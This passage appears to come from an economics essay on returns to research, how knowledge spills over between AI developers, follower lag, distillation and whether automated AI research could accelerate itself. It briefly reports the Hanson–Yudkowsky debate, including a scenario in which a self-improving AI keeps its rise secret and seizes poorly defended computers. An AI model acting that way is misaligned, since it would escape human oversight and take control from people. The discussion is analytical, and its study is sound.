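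Guzey and colleagues make a better objection about new fields. Economists writing a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and could not have predicted transistors from their results. Bloom and colleagues base their reply on figures for the whole economy, but Guzey and colleagues consider total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation. It does reflect many things besides ideas, such as how well an economy matches workers to jobs. But research effort grew 23-fold while productivity growth did not rise at all, so measurement errors would have to be enormous to hide a proportional response.

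The blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies, especially Intel, simply became worse at research. If we count only Intel's spending, research productivity for Moore's law fell by a factor of 347. But Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth from a tiny company into a giant explains much of that fall. The figure is a poor measure of how hard transistors had become to improve, and the main estimate, a factor of 18, does not rely on it.

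Research productivity may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may spend more on protecting their market position, and that governments may have cut basic research too far. In either case, β would be lower than estimated, and an enterprise that avoided these problems could gain more from its size than the estimates imply.

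### More patents, but not more growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so they cannot tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to turn ideas into growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate the two by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They link patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

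Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded companies, they ended slightly lower than they began, which may help explain why earlier studies of such companies were more pessimistic. A 10 percent increase in a firm's research went with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more by the 2010s.

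The effect of patents on growth had not weakened either. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. The growth that firms' own patents do not explain did decline, especially after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that regulation, changes in competition or weaker spillovers from other firms' ideas could be responsible. An article in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

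Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms keep some discoveries secret and patents differ greatly in importance. Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, and citations by other firms. Both measures rose relative to research spending over the whole period. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, fell sharply and then began to recover, as we would expect if new fields bring temporary bursts of ideas.

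These results are easier to reconcile with a low β than with a β of zero. A firm whose stock of patents has grown tenfold needs ten times as many new patents a year to keep the stock growing at the same rate. Patents per dollar can therefore rise while the percentage growth from each dollar falls, which is what the equation predicts when β is between zero and 1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can bring more patents without making a firm's stock grow faster, but they also find that the country's total stock has been growing faster over time.

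Their results are harder to reconcile with the economy's β of 3.4, which implies that each researcher adds fewer ideas over time. But that estimate is based on productivity, not on the number of ideas. If productivity rises only with the fourth root of the stock of ideas, so that it takes 16 times as many ideas to double it, a β of 0.85 for ideas would appear as a β of 3.4 for productivity. An economy that doubled in size would still gain only 23 percent from better technology, whether the difficulty lay in finding ideas or in using them.

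The difference matters to anyone who hopes to restore growth with more research. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint, a vast number of AI researchers could overcome it. But if the main constraint is regulation or weak competition, many of their new ideas might have little effect.

The findings are more encouraging for individual firms, because the growth associated with a firm's own patents held up even as the rest declined. Firms with more than 10,000 employees also regained their share of breakthrough patents, from 59 percent in the 1990s to about 70 percent in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues think this could mean that the largest firms have become better at keeping competitors away from their ideas. If so, the change that slowed the economy would also have made size more valuable to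 firms that were already large.

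## The view that rivals share the gains

Because a design is nonrival, a firm can use it in two factories, and a competitor can use it in a third. If secrecy and patents fail to prevent this, there are still increasing returns, but they occur across the whole industry or the world rather than within the firm.

Economists have long allowed that rivals can share the gains. Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that where many firms in one trade cluster, the secrets of the trade are "as it were in the air". Each firm's costs then fall as the district grows, even if the firm stays the same size. Arrow's theory and Romer's 1986 model share this feature.

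Even slow copying removes most of a larger enterprise's productivity advantage when technology improves slowly. In the earlier example, an enterprise 100 times the size of another produced nearly 390 times as much because each used only its own discoveries. Suppose the small enterprise can instead use everything the large one discovers, but ten years late. If technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, ten years of progress raise output by 16 percent, so the large enterprise produces only 116 times as much.

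When technology improves quickly, even a much shorter delay gives the leader a larger advantage. If better software tripled the work done by each chip every year, a four-month delay would let the leader get 44 percent more work from each chip. The large enterprise would then produce 144 times as much as the small one.

### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of a product from $100 to $90. The inventor could keep the whole saving by still charging $100, or none of it by charging $90. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the saving, or 70 cents here, and that their share then shrinks by about 20 percent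 a year. After ten years the inventor would keep less than 8 cents.

He put the innovator's share of the gains at 2.2 percent over the whole life of an innovation. We can get the same figure by discounting future gains at about 9 percent a year.

This is strong evidence that innovators cannot keep most of the value they create, but it is weaker evidence that rivals get the rest, because much of the other 97.8 percent goes to customers through lower prices. A firm could keep only 2.2 percent of the value of its ideas, or $22 billion of every trillion dollars, and still be far ahead of every competitor.

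One firm's research can help other firms, because they learn from it, or hurt them, because the firm takes their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects and found that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015, covering 1,985 American firms instead of 705.

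The method relies on the fact that two firms can use similar technology without selling similar products. To measure how close two firms are in technology, Lucking and colleagues compare the shares of their patents in 426 classes:

closeness = (sum of a × b over all classes) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Here a and b are the two firms' shares in a class. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the firms have no class in common. If one firm has 80 percent of its patents in computer memory and 20 percent in displays, and another has 60 percent in memory and 40 percent in batteries, their closeness is 0.81. Then $10 billion of research by the second firm counts as $8.1 billion of potentially useful knowledge for the first. The same formula, applied to sales in different industries, measures how directly two firms compete.

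A promising new technology may lead several firms to do more research and also make all of them more productive, so a simple comparison could make its effect look like a spillover. To avoid this, Lucking and colleagues use changes in state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others regardless of how promising it is. They estimate that an extra dollar of research has a return of 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm. Spillovers rose during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, but by the 2010s they were about as large as in the mid-1980s.

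The net effect on a firm's direct competitors, however, is uncertain. A firm's research most helps firms that use similar technology to sell different products, and it hurts firms that sell the same products using different technology. AI developers use similar technology and sell similar products, so a breakthrough at one teaches the others something but also takes some of their customers. The 2013 study also found that smaller firms' research benefits society less, because they work more in technological niches. If that holds for AI, others gain more from the largest developers' research than from that of small ones.

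In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about new products and processes. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Development often took longer than that, so they could learn about a project before it was finished. They typically knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year of its development.

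### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing in 2008 about whether AI would follow this pattern. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself might go "foom", which he explained as becoming far smarter than anything else around, in weeks or hours rather than years or decades (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions). Hanson expected the gains to be spread across many firms and AI systems.

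Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make still better tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals a working system with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

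One failed project is weak evidence. Yudkowsky also replied that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the minds designing them, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the designer itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large if past wins make the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small if competitors buy from each other, if information leaks, or if shared standards make leaked information easy to use. He thought that farming and industry had given winners a smaller lead than some earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

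Yudkowsky agreed that all of these conditions mattered but thought that AI would not meet the last one. Two AIs with different designs might both learn what an apple is, but each would store the knowledge in a form that was useless to the other. Improvements to their code would be just as hard to trade. Each AI would therefore keep most of its gains, even if it tried to share them. He pointed out that AI researchers at the time shared data but hardly ever shared what their programs had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge on a few standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

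On this point Hanson has turned out mostly right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that developers now routinely adapt networks such as BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, to their own tasks. They can also combine two versions of an image model by averaging their weights. A commenter objected that averaging worked only for image models, but developers have since merged language models the same way, provided that both started from the same base model. Differences in design are therefore a weak barrier to sharing, much weaker than an owner's decision to keep the weights secret.

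Yudkowsky's other arguments do not depend on AIs having incompatible designs. Even if AIs traded improvements freely, they would share the gains among themselves, because people could not install the improvements in their own brains. Humanity would be like a country that cannot adopt any new technology. He also observed that many parties can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

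The two also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Hanson accepted that a sudden breakthrough could make one group enormously rich, and gave the example of emulating human brains on computers. If a single group found the last missing piece when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, it would not need years of growth to profit.

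### How far behind the followers are

AI development now offers a test of how quickly ideas spread. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged closed models by 5 to 22 months on various benchmarks. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about 3 months. Its estimate for the first half of 2026 was about 4 months. Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7 months.

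These estimates use different methods, so the change from three months to four is only weak evidence that the delay has grown. But either delay is short given the difference in spending. At annual rates, Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and over 20 times as much as MiniMax, both of which publish capable open-weight models. If each company had to rely on its own discoveries, the two smaller ones probably could not have stayed within months of the frontier.

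However, benchmarks may overstate how good the followers' models are. A developer can train a model to do well on the kinds of questions that public tests contain, and the model may then do worse on a customer's unfamiliar task. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers see a difference between its models and open ones, since they pay a high price for its models when they could run an open one for little more than the cost of the chips.

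### How DeepSeek followed OpenAI

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the approaches that led to good ones. It also showed that results improved with more training and with more time spent on each answer. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

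The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on January 20, 2025, four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition and that o1 scored 79.2 percent. The company published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek took a language model it had already built, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. In a first version, this training alone raised the model's score on the competition problems from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's code. The most valuable thing it learned from o1 may have been that the approach worked, and OpenAI could hardly hide that while selling the product.

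DeepSeek later said this stage of training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the final training run of the underlying model. Neither figure includes failed experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips, and OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for o1. We therefore cannot say how much DeepSeek saved by following OpenAI.

DeepSeek may also have benefited more directly from OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

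DeepSeek's experiments show how well distillation can work. The company used R1 to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of the Alibaba models, with 32 billion weights, then scored 72.6 percent on the competition problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored only 47.0 percent. Distillation had transferred a skill that was expensive to develop to a model with a different design, using only text. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of transfer to be very difficult.

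A company that sells its model's answers cannot fully prevent rivals from training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It can close such accounts, limit access from some countries and hide the model's reasoning, but every useful answer still contains some information about how to produce one. But distillation mainly teaches a follower what the leader's released models can already do, so a developer that relied on it alone would probably stay behind.

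### Publications and people

Ideas also spread because researchers publish them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which then put Google under pressure in its own market. Inventing the transformer and having far more computers than OpenAI did not secure Google's lead.

The leading companies have become more careful about what they publish since then. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and cited competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If followers are only about four months behind, a six-month delay could be long enough for an idea to lose much of its value to them. But DeepSeek and other open-weight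 developers still publish a good deal, and the leaders can read their papers.

Staff who move to a rival take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers, including Trapit Bansal, who had helped develop o1, and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The law still forbids them to take code or documents, but they remember which experiments failed. Such a move narrows the gap between the companies because the new employer gains both the researcher and the ideas, while the old employer keeps the ideas but loses the researcher.

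A developer that understands a leader's method perfectly may still be unable to apply it on the same scale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

### Models that outsiders never see

All of these channels work less well if a company keeps its best models to itself. Competitors cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot access, and they may not know what it can do. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

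Comparisons of released models therefore understate the delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a competitor that matched it four months after its release would have been 11 months behind. Followers may also hold back models, but a developer that wants to attract users with open weights has less reason to wait.

An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, which makes secrecy expensive for a company that needs revenue to pay for its chips. But the company can still use the model for its own research. If that speeds up its work enough, it might gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access, much as Hanson's UberTool planned to keep its tools to itself.

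Leaks through people could also decline. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would understand the latest methods, so spies would have fewer people to recruit, and no competitor could hire the AIs away. But the company would then store nearly all of its expertise in a few files, and a competitor that stole the model weights would gain far more of that expertise than it could by hiring.

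Faster progress would make any given delay more valuable to the leader. The table shows how much more work a leader would get from each chip than a follower that gets all the same software after a delay. It assumes, as before, that at the current pace software triples the work each chip does every year.

| Delay | Current pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.32 times | 2.5 times |
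| 4 months | 1.44 times | 3 times | 39 times |

If progress became ten times as fast, followers would have to catch up within about 12 days for the leader's advantage to stay at 44 percent. People who reverse-engineer a product would not work faster just because its inventor did. But followers with good AI systems of their own could copy faster, and the leader might even sell them the AI they needed. The outcome would then depend on how much worse the followers' systems were and whether the leader was willing to sell.

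A leader would also depend on others for its hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from an AI enterprise that wanted to expand quickly, or wait a few months and deal with a competitor. This is Hanson's point about firms that buy from each other, and it is stronger when the leader is only months ahead. If the lead lasted for years, ASML would have no competitor to deal with instead, and the leader might have time to develop its own machines.

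### Measuring the delay

To find out whether the delay is growing, we would need to know when the leading companies finish their models, not just when they release them. Companies could report this date to a regulator or an outside evaluator without revealing how a model works. Evaluators could then compare each leading model with followers' models on tests with unpublished questions, which would remove most of the benefit of training for well-known benchmarks.

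The average time followers take to match a leader's models also depends on how the average treats models that nobody has matched yet. Suppose followers matched four of a leader's models after four months each, but have not matched a fifth that is now nine months old. The average over the matched models is four months. Including the fifth raises it to at least five, and it keeps rising until someone matches that model. An average that leaves out unmatched models will be slow to show that a leader is pulling further ahead.

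Reports of how far followers lag behind the leader should give both the delay in months and the difference in what the models can do for the same amount of compute. If the delay stays at four months while progress speeds up, the gap in capability grows. Prices provide another check that does not rely on benchmarks. If customers become less willing to pay extra for the best model, followers are probably catching up on the work customers care about.

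Finally, researchers could trace particular methods, as Mansfield did for industrial products. For each important advance in training, they could record when a laboratory first used it, when a second laboratory did, and whether the second learned of it from a paper, a former employee, a product or its own experiments. A fall in the share of advances learned from papers and former employees would be an early sign that secrecy was working, perhaps before the delay between the first and second laboratories had lengthened.

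## Whether AI research repays its own rising cost

People who accept that ideas are nonrival and eventually spread still disagree about whether AI research repays its own rising cost, whether large research organisations get more from each dollar than small ones, and whether a lead widens or narrows.

### When the technology does the research

If AI systems can do AI research, a method that halves the compute needed to run them lets a laboratory run twice as many on the same chips. Research effort then grows along with algorithmic efficiency, even if the laboratory buys no chips and hires nobody. In most industries, better technology does not supply more researchers. A better variety of corn raises yields, for example, but a seed company still has to hire and pay its next plant breeder.

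Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which AI systems write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two systems need 3 months to write the next 6 papers, four systems then need 4.5 months to write 18, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

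Research becomes harder in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers, and the returns to research, r, measure exactly this. In the idea production function, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than one. Each doubling of efficiency then takes the time of the previous doubling multiplied by

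2^(λ(1/r − 1))

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Change from each doubling to the next | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15 percent longer | 21.5 months | 10.3 years |
| 1 | None | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4 percent shorter | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 1.89 | 28 percent shorter | 10 days | 1.7 years |

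A lower λ makes the changes smaller but does not reverse them. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.89, each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last, instead of 28 percent less.

This condition is much stricter than the one for increasing returns to scale, which the American economy meets with an r of only about 0.29.

If r stayed constant at any value above one, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which it guesses are 6 to 16 factors of ten away when AI first takes over all AI research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after software has covered a sixth of that distance, and progress stops accelerating. If the limits are 11 factors of ten away, this happens after nearly two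 factors of ten.

Progress can still be fast when r is below one. Replacing a few thousand people with far more AI researchers would speed up research at once, whatever happened afterwards. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold within a year.

### Estimating r from human research

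No laboratory has yet handed all of its research over to AI, so economists estimate r from years when people did nearly all of it. If efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples every year while research inputs double, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.58.

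The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers test every proposed change, so the number of tests is a good record of their effort. They also estimate how much each new version improves playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these improvements into equivalent computing time and found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above one.

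In other fields, researchers usually have only an average rate of progress over several years, and they estimate effort from the number of people who published papers or worked at AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
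|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

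Most of the central values are above one, but their agreement counts for less because the estimates share much of their evidence. For example, three of them use data on image recognition. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others reflect the judgement of the people who made the estimates.

Forethought's value of 1.2 for r depends heavily on judgement. Forethought started with an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It then raised the value to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. It lowered this to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods suited to ever larger computers. It then subtracted 0.5 on the assumption that software research will become harder by 2030. Every step is reasonable,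 but the doubling rests mostly on small experiments. Without the doubling, the same steps would give an r of about 0.6.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Measuring research effort with a single number assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above one for both.

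If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research output. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, even unlimited AI labour would raise output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips over all of them.

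Tadepalli combined four estimates of yearly efficiency improvement. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, and dividing each estimate by that growth rate gives the value r would have if based on that estimate alone.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly improvement | Weight | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open-weight models, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
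| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, which gives the r of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measured capability through task length. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined these estimates with data on how long tasks take people, and calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining work. Less than half of the increase in task length came from better software rather than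 more training compute, but the capability returns were still 3.45, well above one.

That figure is weakly supported because it depends on how much work consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks of more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours more than halves the estimated rate at which tasks become rarer as they get longer. The capability returns would then be about 1.4, closer to the threshold but still above it.

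To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from a plausible range for each input. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, and different choices would have changed it. With the same spread, the efficiency condition would have held in about three quarters of the efficiency draws if they had centred on the estimate from running costs, and in little more than a quarter if they had centred on the average of the other three estimates. The calculation also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments, and assumes that people will always be necessary for some tasks.

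Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning everything else would remove 24 percent.

### A 15 percent gain per capability point

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a laboratory must get from a slightly better model for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

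They take r to be one, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Historically, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. If r is one, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the rate of progress constant. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent to sustain that rate, and progress accelerates if it raises effort by more.

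Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies of programmers had found no clear benefit from AI. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the threshold of 15 percent, at which productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

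Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent per point. Staff time is also just one input to research, so a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research.

But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and better models may have helped much more towards the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the gain would have been 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, so their result gives little reassurance about the next few years.

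The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. If research inputs still tripled each year, a tenfold improvement would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Across the full range, the threshold would be between 4 and 24 percent. The finding that progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on a highly uncertain rate of efficiency improvement.

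### Feedback through revenue and the wider economy

All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed how these effects combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

Cunningham and colleagues apply their result by adding up the strengths of three kinds of feedback. First, better AI finds better algorithms. Second, it raises output, which pays for more training compute and generates more data. Third, the extra output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the combined strength is greater than one. With strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate even though none of the three would be enough alone.

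An r below one for software therefore does not rule out acceleration, though it would then need a growing supply of chips. It would probably also be slower, because companies can copy software in minutes but need years to build chip factories and power stations.

The economy as a whole shows little sign of such feedback yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

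The feedback is easier to see within a single AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Much of the money comes from investors who expect future profits, so the feedback could weaken quickly if they lost confidence.

### Anthropic's figures on compute and automation

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much a model's capabilities have improved, subtract the part that extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. If they overestimate the growth of training compute, they underestimate the growth of efficiency.

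In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggested that this might have happened. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically overstated the training compute of Anthropic's models, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

The effect on r depends on which models' training compute was misestimated. If the estimates were double the true figure for every model, compute would still have grown at the same rate and r would not change. But if they were right for a model from two years ago and double the true figure for the latest one, growth in compute would be overstated and growth in efficiency understated. For example, if published figures showed training compute growing 16-fold over the two years and efficiency growing 9-fold, the true figures would be 8-fold and 18-fold.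 Efficiency would then have improved about 4.2-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

The next table shows how this would change r. The second row uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate, as Tadepalli reports it, that research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year if we count both research compute and staff.

| Research inputs counted | r with published compute figures | r with corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.28 | 1.68 |
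| Staff and research compute | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The correction raises r in the second row from just below one to clearly above it. But it would hardly affect the estimates for chess and image recognition, or Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07. Half of Tadepalli's estimate depends on the cost of running open-weight models, and most of the rest depends on models from before 2024.

A model can also need little training compute because it was distilled from a larger one. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, which makes efficiency appear to grow faster than it did. So although Kaplan's statement is evidence for a higher r, we can't tell how much higher without knowing how much compute went into producing the training data.

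Anthropic has also published an estimate of how much of its research AI already does. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic, according to Tadepalli, divided the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far Claude had automated it. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

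This allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability condition. If we treat the work that Claude led as work that AI can do, the share left for people fell from about 99 percent to 74 percent in six months. At that pace, the capability returns would be about 1.7 if better software caused all of the change, and 0.8 if it caused 46 percent, as Tadepalli assumes. Both are well below 3.45, but they are weak evidence that the condition fails, because six months is a short period and Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models.

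Other evidence points to rapid automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

Automation also makes r harder to estimate. If AI has doubled each researcher's productivity over two years, research effort has grown faster than staff numbers. Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.76, unless efficiency also improved faster than assumed.

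### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not give them more chips. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the compute available for experiments limits progress, r overstates how fast AI research would accelerate, because it was estimated from years when laboratories were adding compute as well as people.

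Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If, in a simple model, research effort is compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), doubling the number of AI researchers while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26 percent. This is equivalent to dividing r by three, which reduces even the highest central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63.

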